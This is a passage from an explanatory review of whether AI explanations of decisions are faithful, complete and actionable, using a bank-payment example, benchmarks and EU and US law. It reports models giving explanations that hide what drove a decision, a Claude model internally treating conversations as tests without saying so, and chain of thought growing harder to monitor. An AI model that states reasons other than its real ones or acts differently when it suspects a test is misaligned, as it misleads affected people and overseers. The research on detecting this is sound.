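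GPT-5.4 may look unfaithful because it has several routes to an answer. Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this out, but their argument reverses an inequality. They argue that if a model has k independent routes, removing one step disrupts at most one route in k, so necessity is at most 1/k. From the score of 0.1% on film reviews, they infer that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But if necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1 divided by necessity, so a score of 0.1% means no more than 1,000 routes. Two are enough to produce a score of 0, as in the payment example.

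A written step can also be true without having any effect. Before writing anything, a model may have worked out from the file that R3 applies, then described this accurately in its first sentence. Deleting that sentence would not change the earlier calculation. A rule engine's letter is an extreme example, because a program writes it after the decision but it can still list exactly which rules fired.

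In a summary of their paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues distinguish whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer from whether the explanation's text helped cause that answer. They expect the difference to grow, because more capable models can do more of their reasoning before writing anything. Step removal tests only whether the text affected the answer. A low score means the auditor cannot treat the written steps as the way the model reached its verdict, but it doesn't show that the steps are false.

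### Measuring confidence instead of the final answer

A model might become much less confident after losing a step and still give the same answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss of confidence using logits, the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens. The researchers introduce an error into one step, cut off everything that follows and compare the model's confidence before and after these changes.

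Their measure of confidence, LD, is the gap between the highest logit of a correct answer and the highest logit of a wrong one, divided by a constant that makes different models comparable. The loss of confidence is:

NLDD = 100 × (LD with the original steps − LD with the error) / |LD with the original steps|

If the gap falls from 4 to 1, the result is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the result is −50, meaning the error made the model more confident in the correct answer.

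Ye and colleagues tested how much three small open models' answers depended on their written steps in matching brackets, logical deduction and school mathematics. Higher scores indicate greater dependence. On the deduction task, Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.3 and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored 20.6. Gemma-2-9B scored −52.5 but got 99% of the answers right, so its correct answers did not need the written deduction. In mathematics, Llama and DeepSeek both scored above 96, so their answers depended heavily on the steps.

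Steps about 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning had the most influence, and later steps had little effect or a negative one. A bank that quoted only the last few lines of a model's reasoning to a customer might quote the part that mattered least. But these numbers combine the effect of the error with that of cutting off the remaining steps, so they do not isolate the effect of a single step. The method also needs access to logits, which a bank that rents a model over the internet may not have. It has not yet been applied to legal tasks or frontier models.

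### Explanations that help predict behavior

Mayne and colleagues take a more favorable view of explanations. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior in similar cases. If a model's explanation for finding no heart disease is that the patient was young, an observer would expect the answer to change for an older patient. The researchers can then test that prediction by giving the model the older patient's case.

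They used seven collections of data on subjects such as heart disease, income, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. None concerned law. From these they drew 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as observers, predicting each answer once with the explanation and once without it. The measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

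NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped the observers by swapping each explanation for one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was consistently more useful, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider cannot get from the answer alone. They may have learned this information in training, without observing their own calculations.

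The explanation misled all five observers into the wrong prediction in about 6% to 9% of cases with the larger models, and up to 15% with the smallest. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, without mentioning gender. When the researchers swapped the genders, it steered the car into the men.

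However, these errors did not usually involve protected characteristics. In the income data, explanations were most misleading about the effects of education and occupation, while sex, race and age made little difference to the error rate. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features that mattered to the task, rather than hiding a bias.

Prediction differs from faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. If a rule engine stops at R3, a letter that cites only the payee is faithful, but an observer who didn't know the rules might wrongly predict that the bank would send an unapproved $14,000 to a different payee. A letter that cited both prohibitions would lead the observer to the right prediction, although it would be only partly faithful. The measure therefore rewards completeness as well as accuracy about the process.

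### Why the findings are compatible

Explanations can help on average but be unreliable in a particular case. In the example with a gain of 30%, the observers would still be wrong about 21 cases in 100. The correlations that Pawar and colleagues found are also positive but far from 1. Across all the advisor profiles, the factors that models cited most often were also the most influential, with a correlation of 0.903 for necessity, yet individual explanations often left out a stronger factor. A compliance team could learn from many explanations that payees and amounts influence a model's decisions, but it couldn't trust the reason given in one customer's letter.

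The tests also measure different things, because a text can contain information about a decision without having caused it. When a model judges a film review, it may not need its written reasoning, so the step-removal score is low, but an observer can still learn from that reasoning which words the model found negative. Mayne and colleagues got similar results whether they used explanations written for users or the models' chains of thought.

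Which test a bank should use depends on what the explanation is for. If staff use it to anticipate how the model will treat similar payments, the bank should test whether it helps them predict those decisions. If the bank states in a letter that the listing led to the refusal, it should test that claim by changing the listing and the other facts, separately and together. An auditor who intends to stop bad verdicts by checking the written reasoning needs to know that the verdict depends on that reasoning.

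### Evidence from activations

All these tests except the logit measure and the legal audit of phrase interactions rely on the model's inputs and outputs. Reading a model's activations could show whether information about the listing or the amount was present before the model wrote its reasons.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Anthropic that translates a model's activations into text. The tool has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to contain information about the activation. The trained tools recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in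 the activations.

The researchers used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Its descriptions indicated that Claude was treating some conversations as tests, although Claude had not written this. In another case, early versions of the model had answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker, which led them to faulty training data that paired translated English prompts with foreign-language replies.

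The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were connected to the model's behavior. While Claude was completing a rhyme about a carrot, the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit" before Claude had written the second line. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude changed its rhyme to match about half the time. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description alone, because the edit changed what Claude wrote.

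The descriptions can also be false. For a text about a royal dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs across neighboring tokens is more likely to be true. But researchers have no independent record of what a model has represented internally, so they have to corroborate the descriptions by other means, as they did with the rhyme and the training data.

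In the payment case, suppose the model cites R3, but the descriptions of its activations keep mentioning the payee's foreign surname and not the list. This would not prove that the surname caused the refusal, because the model could have represented the surname without using it. The auditor could change the payee's surname, keep the listing, and see whether the verdict changes. Since R2 and R3 would both produce a refusal whatever the surname, the auditor should repeat the test on an approved payment to an unlisted payee.

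Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey gives this as a reason to develop tools that read activations directly. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it uses on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main defense.

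## Does the explanation give every reason, and can the person act on it?

Suppose a rule engine checks R3 first, refuses the $14,000 payment and stops. The bank tells the customer by letter that the payee is on the list. This explanation is true, faithful and legally valid. The customer then tries to send the same amount to another payee and is refused again because no officer has approved the payment.

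The letter is incomplete if the bank wants customers to learn of every prohibition that applied. It also gives no recourse, meaning that the customer cannot change the verdict by changing what the letter names. These faults often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

### Right answers with missing grounds

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, measured how often language models reach the right decision without stating all the grounds for it. They used four kinds of task:

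- answering policy questions, such as whether a buyer can reclaim value added tax on a computer for private use
- deciding what follows from a contract
- deciding whether a person meets the conditions of an administrative rule
- deciding whether a basketball transaction, such as a trade of players, complies with the NBA's collective bargaining agreement.

Six open models each answered 904 prompts 16 times, for a total of 86,784 responses. Each response had written reasoning and a one-line decision. A response counted as complete only if it passed five checks, which are shown here with failures from the payment case.

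| Check | What the response must do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rule use | Apply the governing rule to each condition | It notes the missing approval but never mentions R2 |
| Condition | Judge every required condition correctly | It never considers whether an officer approved the payment |
| Evidence | Support each judgment from the supplied material | It assumes that the payee is listed because the name sounds familiar |
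| Aggregation | Explain how all the judgments lead to the decision | It judges both prohibitions but bases the decision on only one |
| Outcome | Give the right decision | It says that the bank may send the payment |

GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the claims from each piece of reasoning without access to the reference answer or the model's one-line decision, so it could not use them to fill in missing steps. An ordinary program then labeled each response by comparing its claims with a reference list of required grounds. To test these labels, three senior legal professionals independently reviewed 720 responses, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label for 87.08% of them. Using the human labels instead changed the share of correct answers with incomplete grounds by less than two percentage points on each task.

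On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete grounds. The rate ranged from 24.8% for Qwen3.5-27B to 76.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and the larger model in each of the three families had the lower rate. Failures to use the right rule made up the largest share of the problem, about 36%. Giving the models longer excerpts from the original documents usually made their grounds less complete.

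In one of the researchers' examples, two responses correctly reject a claim. One rejects it because it was late, overlooking a valid waiver of the deadline. The other mentions the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy does not cover the loss. Both would get full marks on a test that scored only the decision, although the first would mislead the claimant about why the claim failed.

### When a short argument is enough

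Other responses fail for a less serious reason. In one contract task, the correct answer was "negative" if the contract contradicted at least one of three conditions. A model judged all three correctly, found one contradiction and answered "negative". The argument was valid, but the response counted as incomplete because its final step did not mention the other two conditions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their standard requires more than stated grounds that are enough to justify the decision.

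Without the aggregation check, the average failure rate falls only from 40.2% to 35.7%. Some of the remaining failures are responses that skipped a condition after another had settled the answer, so the share of seriously defective explanations is uncertain. The standard suits an auditor who wants a record of every check better than a customer who wants to know why the bank refused a payment. The scores also apply to the models' written reasoning, not to letters to customers.

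Telling the models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence helped little. In a matched comparison, the share of correct answers with incomplete grounds fell from 40.1% to 38.1% when the models wrote in free prose, and to 38.8% when they filled in a form.

A test with logic puzzles also suggests that models find one justification much more easily than all of them. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models to find every separate set of premises that proves a conclusion. For example, Emma might be allowed into a vault because she has the right PIN, a matching fingerprint or a security escort. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, found at least one valid proof in 96% of puzzles but only about 60% of all proofs. In puzzles with eight or more proofs, it found 48% of them. The puzzles are artificial, but a refusal with several independent grounds has the same structure.

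### Can another model find the omissions?

A bank might use a second language model to check whether its explanations are complete. Zhao and colleagues tested 15 language models and three existing scoring models as evaluators, without giving them the reference grounds. They measured how often each evaluator scored a randomly chosen complete response above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 50%. When all the responses had correct answers, the best evaluator reached 57.26%, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 55.99%.

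One example concerned a benefit for people whose disability had required treatment and would probably have led to discharge from the army. The applicant's father had lost a leg while serving, but the file did not mention treatment or discharge. The model correctly answered that the evidence was insufficient, though its reasoning included the line "He lost a leg, likely discharged." Three judges gave this reasoning a 90% to 98% probability of being complete, and one of them said it assessed all the rule's conditions.

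The researchers also trained a model on their own labels, which raised the score to 69.24%. At the threshold they chose, the model detected only about a third of the incomplete responses with correct answers.

A separate medical study, *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), had similar results with older models. It used three language models to look for dangerous omissions in chatbots' answers to patients. Apart from one setup that the researchers excluded as circular, the models scored between 49% and 66% on the same measure. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all answers. Even when a model and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time.

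Experts disagree about which omissions matter. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer to a Thai bar exam question that reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive provision. One human examiner gave it 1 mark because of this omission, while the other two gave it 7 and 8. Three language models gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6.

In human-rights cases, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that model judges agreed with one another far more than with trained annotators, and were too generous about the hardest step, deciding whether a restriction on a right is proportionate. The models' closer agreement therefore does not make them better judges, and a bank that used several models to check its letters could mistake a shared bias for confirmation.

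Logic puzzles have clearer standards, so programs can help more. Wu and colleagues had a language model translate each step of a proof into formal logic and then used a theorem prover to check it. This method agreed with human experts on 95% of proofs, compared with 84% for the best language-model judge. A bank could use this method only for rules it can reliably translate into formal logic.

### Recourse when several reasons apply

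Arunkumar proposes a test that avoids much of the argument over what to include. An explanation is recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites, and to nothing else, would reverse the refusal. Write D(x) for the verdict on the facts x, and C for the cited facts that the person may change. Then:

RV = 1 if some y that differs from x only in C has D(y) = permitted, and RV = 0 otherwise.

Whether an explanation passes depends on the minimal sufficient reasons for the refusal. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of facts that secures the refusal whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer do so if any fact were removed from the set. The payment case has two:

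- Reason A: the payee is on the list.
- Reason B: the amount is above $10,000, and no officer has approved the payment.

The verified identity is not part of either reason, since it counts in the customer's favor.

Arunkumar's proposition is that an explanation gives recourse if and only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every minimal sufficient reason. The idea comes from existing work in formal logic, and the payment case shows why it holds.

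Suppose the letter cites only the payee. Changing the payee won't help the customer, because the amount and the missing approval are enough for a refusal by themselves. The same problem arises whenever a letter cites none of the facts that make up one sufficient reason for refusal.

Now suppose the letter cites the payee and the missing approval, so it includes a fact from each reason. The person can then get the payment through by choosing an unlisted payee and getting an officer's approval. Some change to the cited facts has to work. If none did, the remaining facts, the amount and the verified identity, would be enough for a refusal and so would contain a minimal sufficient reason. But the only such reasons are A and B, and each contains a fact that the letter cites.

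| Facts cited in the letter | Reason A | Reason B | Can changing them help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Touched | Untouched | No |
| Amount and approval | Untouched | Touched | No |
| Payee and approval | Touched | Touched | Yes |
| Payee and amount | Touched | Touched | Yes |

The letter citing the payee and approval gives the customer recourse, but it is incomplete because it omits the amount, which was also among the grounds for the decision. Arunkumar found that 23% of the recourse-valid explanations were incomplete in this sense. The letter citing the amount and approval states one full reason, but acting on it doesn't change the verdict. Necessity scores don't detect this problem either, because changing any single fact leaves the verdict the same.

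Whether the customer can act on the explanation also depends on what they want. If they have to pay this particular person, choosing another payee doesn't help, and no explanation can give them recourse, because the listing rules out the payment whatever else changes. The most useful letter would make clear that neither a smaller amount nor an officer's approval would make a difference.

### How often one reason is enough

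Giving one reason is enough only if it shares a changeable fact with every other reason. Arunkumar checked how often this is true in seven sets of rules. Two are example policies in Cedar, a language for controlling access to software, and two are templates for Gatekeeper, which screens requests to run programs on shared computers. The other three are simplified versions of US rules on food assistance (SNAP), public housing and federal student aid.

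In six of the seven rule sets, 95% to 100% of refusals with two or more reasons could not be reversed by fixing just one of them. The exception was a Cedar policy modeled on the software site GitHub, where every reason involves the user's role, so changing the role could resolve them all. The benefit rules are at the other extreme because any one disqualifying condition is enough for a refusal.

| Rules | Refusals with two or more reasons | Of these, one reason is never enough | Of these, nothing the applicant can change would help |
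|---|---|---|---|
| Food assistance | 70% | 95% | 45% |
| Student aid | 95% | 99.8% | 70% |
| Public housing | 96% | 100% | 86% |

The percentages give equal weight to each possible combination of facts, and real applicants may fail fewer rules. The last column treats facts such as citizenship as unchangeable. A complete list of reasons would still give no recourse to applicants who fail a rule because of such a fact.

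Arunkumar's main example is a family that applies for public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit. The family also owns a home it could live in, which is a separate ground for refusal. Gemma-4-12B's explanation gave only the excess assets as the reason and cited the right regulation. If the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, the housing authority would still refuse because of the home. The family could change both facts, so an explanation that named both would have given it recourse.

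### Twenty models and the wrong question

Arunkumar then had 20 models explain refusals under the seven sets of rules. Each model received the request, the decision and the rules, and wrote two to four sentences for an audit log. When a refusal had several reasons, the five frontier models gave recourse 92% to 99% of the time. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters (the stored numbers a model computes with) did so 44% to 97% of the time, and those with 8 to 21 billion did so 23% to 70% of the time.

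Qwen3-14B, one of the 20 models, listed the facts cited in every explanation, including its own. A program then worked out whether changing those facts could reverse the refusal. Arunkumar labeled 200 explanations by hand, and those labels led to the same verdict on recourse as Qwen3-14B's 95% of the time.

When a refusal had only one reason, checking whether the stated reason was correct did well at distinguishing helpful explanations from unhelpful ones. The check scored 93% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. When there were several reasons, it scored 49%, so it revealed almost nothing about whether the person could act on the explanation. Of the explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37% left the person with no way to get a different verdict.

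Language-model judges had the same trouble when prompted to rate whether the reasons were true. Three judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings scored 56% to 62% at separating explanations that gave recourse from those that didn't. The same prompt also had them judge whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named. On that question, GPT-6 Luna scored 97%, Gemma-4-31B 92% and Qwen3.8-27B 67%.

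So a judge that misses an omission may still predict correctly that the person's next request will fail. This is easier than the task in *RGDT-Bench*, since the judge only has to work through one hypothetical case, not decide what a full justification should contain. A bank would still need to test its judge against computed answers, because Qwen3.8-27B did much worse than the other two.

### Reasoning and asking for every rule

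Reasoning before answering raised the share of explanations that gave recourse in four open models. For refusals with several reasons, their shares rose from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. Instructing the models to name every rule that caused the refusal raised the share by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had started below 90%. Both methods became less reliable as the number of reasons grew. The table gives the average share of explanations that gave recourse.

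| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models told to name every rule | Open models that reason first | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Only 34 cases had four or more reasons, so the last row is the least certain. The frontier models ran at low reasoning effort, except Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran at its default setting. In a rerun of those 34 cases at high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, but Haiku rose only from 76% to 78%.

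Telling models to name every rule worked much better here than telling them to cover every ground did in *RGDT-Bench*. To give recourse, a model only has to cite one changeable fact from each reason, while a complete response in *RGDT-Bench* also has to give the rule and evidence for each condition and explain how the conditions combine. Arunkumar's standard prompt also limited the explanation to a few sentences, which may have led models to mention one reason when they could have found more.

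Telling three small models to say exactly what the person would need to change made almost no difference to their recourse rates, which changed by −6 to +2 percentage points. Asking for advice does not seem to make a model check whether a second rule would block the person again.

### Does the advice work as written?

Recourse validity is a lenient test because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, even if it doesn't say which change. For example, a letter could cite both the payee and the missing approval but advise the customer only to choose another payee. The letter would pass, although a customer who followed the advice would be refused again.

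Arunkumar therefore had a model extract the changes each explanation proposed, and reran the rules with exactly those changes. Following the advice of three small models worked in only 17% to 21% of cases, although 25% to 34% of their explanations were recourse-valid. Even when an explanation was recourse-valid, its advice worked only about 60% of the time.

In another test, 13 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, explained the refusal directly to the person who had made the request. Their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of cases, while 37% to 95% of their explanations were recourse-valid. Nobody checked by hand whether the extracting model had extracted the proposed changes correctly, so the figures for advice that worked as written are less reliable than those for recourse validity. The test did not involve real applicants.

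### Starting from the decision function

Arunkumar recommends building explanations from the decision function, the program that turns the facts into a verdict, and judging them by whether acting on them works. In the payment case, a program could treat the amount, approval, listing and identity check as four yes-or-no facts and try all 16 combinations. It would find Reasons A and B, which a language model could then put into sentences. When three small models received every reason this way, they gave recourse in 95% of refusals on average, compared with 23% to 40% when they had to find the reasons themselves.

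If an engine normally stops at the first prohibition, it or a second program would have to check the remaining rules after the decision. The bank's letter could separate the reason for the decision from what the extra checks found: "We refused this payment because the payee is on the list. It would also need an officer's approval." Large rulebooks may have too many combinations to try one by one, and a mistake in encoding the rules would lead to wrong advice.

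A language model that narrates the decision needs at least the text of the rules. Without that text, the recourse rate of Gemma-4-31B, the best open model in the study, fell from 97% to 58%.

The method is harder to apply if a language model made the decision, because there are no explicit rules from which to compute the reasons. Asking the model which changes would reverse its decision is a poor substitute. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested whether models could name changes that were both enough to reverse their own predictions and as small as possible. No model managed both on any dataset. Before sending the advice to a customer, a bank could instead submit the altered case to the model and check whether the verdict changes.

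### The costs of naming every ground

When Arunkumar told the small open models to name every rule, their explanations grew from an average of 3.3 cited facts to 4.6. Official guidance on US credit refusals says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, but in the cases with four or more independent reasons, the smallest change that changed the decision involved 4.5 facts on average. A bank could keep a refusal letter readable by listing the changes the customer needs to make and putting the full list of reasons in an attachment.

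Models told to name every rule also cite more facts that played no part in the refusal. This instruction raised Gemma-3-12B's recourse rate from 23% to 84%, but the share of cited facts that belonged to a real reason fell from 90% to 75%. Recourse validity cannot detect this, because an explanation that cites every changeable fact in the file will always pass if any change can help. If a letter listed the customer's verified identity among the problems, the customer could needlessly take a passport to a branch. The test therefore needs a second score for how many of the cited facts mattered.

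The remaining drawback of giving every reason for a refusal is that people learn more about the rules and may use that knowledge to get around them. A customer who knows that R2 applies above $10,000 could split $14,000 into two payments of $7,000. Arunkumar accepts this concern for systems that control access to computers, but argues that the balance is different for public benefits. An applicant who fixes one problem and then meets another loses time and money that the agency could have saved them.

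Arunkumar suggests that agencies should either name every reason or say that more than one applies. A bank that wanted to keep its threshold secret could write, "The payee is on our list, and changing the payee alone will not be enough." The customer would not know what else to change, but could ask the bank before trying again. A bank whose engine stops at R3 would not have the information to write even this sentence, because the engine does not check whether R2 also prohibits the payment.

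## Does the explanation justify the decision in law?

A customer who cannot change the facts may still dispute the refusal. If the dispute reaches a court, the judge will ask whether the grounds in the bank's letter support the refusal under the law, and may not care whether the engine checked R3 before R2. Some laws also give people a right to learn how a computer reached its decision, and a letter that satisfies the judge can still violate that right.

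### Reasons and causes

Legal theorists argued about this distinction long before software made decisions. In "The Judgment Intuitive" (1929), the US federal judge Joseph Hutcheson admitted that he decided hard cases by waiting for a hunch and then looking for legal reasons to support it. Jerome Frank argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges usually work backward from a conclusion. Both were legal realists, part of a loose movement that doubted whether written opinions show why judges decide as they do.

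Richard Wasserstrom replied in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) that this confuses how a judge arrived at a decision, which may have involved a hunch or a prejudice, with whether good legal reasons support it. Scientists make the same distinction. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but experiments determine whether it is right.

The reply is strongest where having to justify a decision can stop a bad one. A judge has to drop a hunch that no legal reason supports. In the payment case, nobody could justify sending the money, because R3 prohibits it. But if the payee were not on the list, an officer could approve or reject the $14,000 payment under R2 and give respectable reasons either way. Those reasons would not show why the officer made that choice.

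### Data protection law and the process "actually applied"

When a computer makes a decision about a person without human involvement, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally lets the person contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this information must describe in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

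A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency replied that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The Austrian court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information did not match the real assessment.

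The Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had sent her, it had to explain how it reached the real one. The Court also ruled that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. Article 15 therefore requires an explanation to be faithful to how the decision was reached. A bank that copied a language model's stated reasons into its letters could easily breach it, since the explanations from the models that Pawar and colleagues tested often omitted a factor that influenced the decision more than one they included.

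The explanation must also be short and clear. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a looser standard than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness. A letter about such changes would be equally correct for two engines that check R2 and R3 in opposite orders, because the engines always reach the same verdict.

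Article 15 does not require the explanation to justify the decision. A bank whose engine used the mistyped $1,000 limit would comply by telling the customer about that limit. The customer could then contest the refusal, which the judges described as the main purpose of the right.

The customer has a harder time finding out whether the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that the agency disclose its formula, the values it gave the woman for each factor, and other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court may therefore be able to check an explanation when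 the customer cannot.

### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. It requires the organization using the system to explain what part the system played in reaching the decision, along with "the main elements of the decision taken" (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). These elements could be the legal grounds, the facts that mattered most, or both, and the article does not require them to be enough to justify the decision.

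The right applies only to high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, and only if EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. The annex includes credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, but not routine payment checks. A simple rule engine may fall outside the Act because an introductory passage excludes software that only executes rules written by people. But the boundary is unclear because a 2026 amendment includes expert systems in its list of AI technologies.

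*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer federation BEUC, argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling should also define the right in Article 86. The explanation would then have to describe the actual decision-making process in enough detail for people to recognize a breach of their rights. A commentary from the research program AlgoSoc predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

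Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, according to *Article 86*, a page of an unofficial guide to the Act. The legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Act's remaining provisions took effect that day, except those that lawmakers had postponed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the high-risk regime but not Article 86.

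But it delayed the section that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk until December 2, 2027. An organization could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. Systems in use before that date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

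Regulation B, which implements the US law against credit discrimination, gives people who are refused credit a right to the specific, principal reasons. Under the official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor cannot say only that the applicant's score was too low.

Regulation B requires a lender to state the principal reasons for refusing an application, but not to justify the refusal. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

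The commentary's advice against giving more than four reasons is not a fixed limit. It also accepts several ways of choosing the principal reasons from a credit score. One is to find where the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed. Another uses the average of all applicants. Here is an invented example:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
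|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 18 | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| Length of residence | 12 | 15 | 3 | 25 | 13 |

The first method ranks income highest and the second ranks length of residence highest, although the lender calculated the score in the same way. Neither method tests whether a higher income or a longer residence would have changed the decision.

The commentary is stricter about automatic refusals. If a single factor, such as a bankruptcy, triggers the refusal, the lender must name that factor. An engine that stops at the first prohibition makes this easy because its trace contains the factor.

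### Chenery and the grounds an agency gave

US federal agencies face a different rule. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court can uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. The managers of a company had bought shares in it while it was reorganizing, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange these for shares in the new company on the same terms as other investors. The SEC relied on earlier court decisions about managers' duties, which the Supreme Court found did not support the refusal. In court, the SEC's lawyers also cited the agency's experience with reorganizations. The SEC had not relied on that experience when it refused the exchange, so the Court would not consider it.

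The case went back to the SEC, which reached the same result based on its experience and the statute. In 1947, the Supreme Court upheld the new decision. So an agency cannot defend a decision in court by replacing a bad explanation with a better one, but it can decide again and give the better one then. If an agency's engine stops at the first ground for refusing a benefit, the agency should check the other grounds before it sends the notice.

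Decisions that the law made unavoidable are an exception. In *Morgan Stanley v. Public Utility District No. 1* (2008), the Supreme Court said that sending a case back to the agency would be pointless if the agency had to reach the same result. A mandatory prohibition such as R3 could fall under this exception, but a decision to withhold approval under R2 would not.

*Chenery* mainly requires an agency to justify its decision adequately. The agency must have acted on the grounds it gives, but courts normally accept its statement of those grounds and rarely question officials about their thinking. The table shows how three letters from the payment case would fare if these laws applied to the bank.

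| Letter and engine | GDPR and Regulation B | *Chenery* |
|---|---|---|
| "The payee is on the list", from an engine that stopped at R3 | Complies | The refusal stands |
| "The payment is above $10,000 and no officer approved it", from the same engine | Does not comply, because the engine never checked the amount | The refusal probably stands, unless evidence shows that the bank made up the reason |
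| "The payment is above $1,000 and no officer approved it", from an engine with a mistyped limit | Complies | The refusal falls |

### Checking food-benefit notices against the law

A program can check whether a letter justifies a decision without access to the system that made it. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tried this with CalFresh, California's food-assistance program. They took 50 cases from a public database of appeals, ten for each of five eligibility topics. From each hearing record, they reconstructed the county's explanation, its decision and the facts. Their system has four stages:

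1. It builds a vocabulary of legal terms from the regulations, such as "gross income" and "household size", and merges near-duplicates.
2. OpenAI's o1 model translates each regulation into a logical rule, which the system stores with its citation.
3. The system encodes the facts of the case and the decision, and o1 translates the explanation into logic.
4. A solver checks whether the rules, facts, explanation and decision can all be true together. If they cannot, it returns a small set of conflicting rules.

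In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. He received $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, for a total of $2,678.41. The researchers used a limit of $2,082, and the solver found no conflict. When they changed the decision to "eligible" without changing the explanation, the solver found a conflict and returned the income rule.

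They did the same with all 50 cases, to see whether the system would accept each original explanation and reject it once the decision was reversed. The last column shows how well the system identified the relevant rule, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score falls if the system misses that rule or adds others.

| Topic | Correct results | Score for finding the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 100% | 0.83 |
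| Residency | 100% | 0.79 |
| Resources | 100% | 0.72 |
| Student status | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 0.51 |

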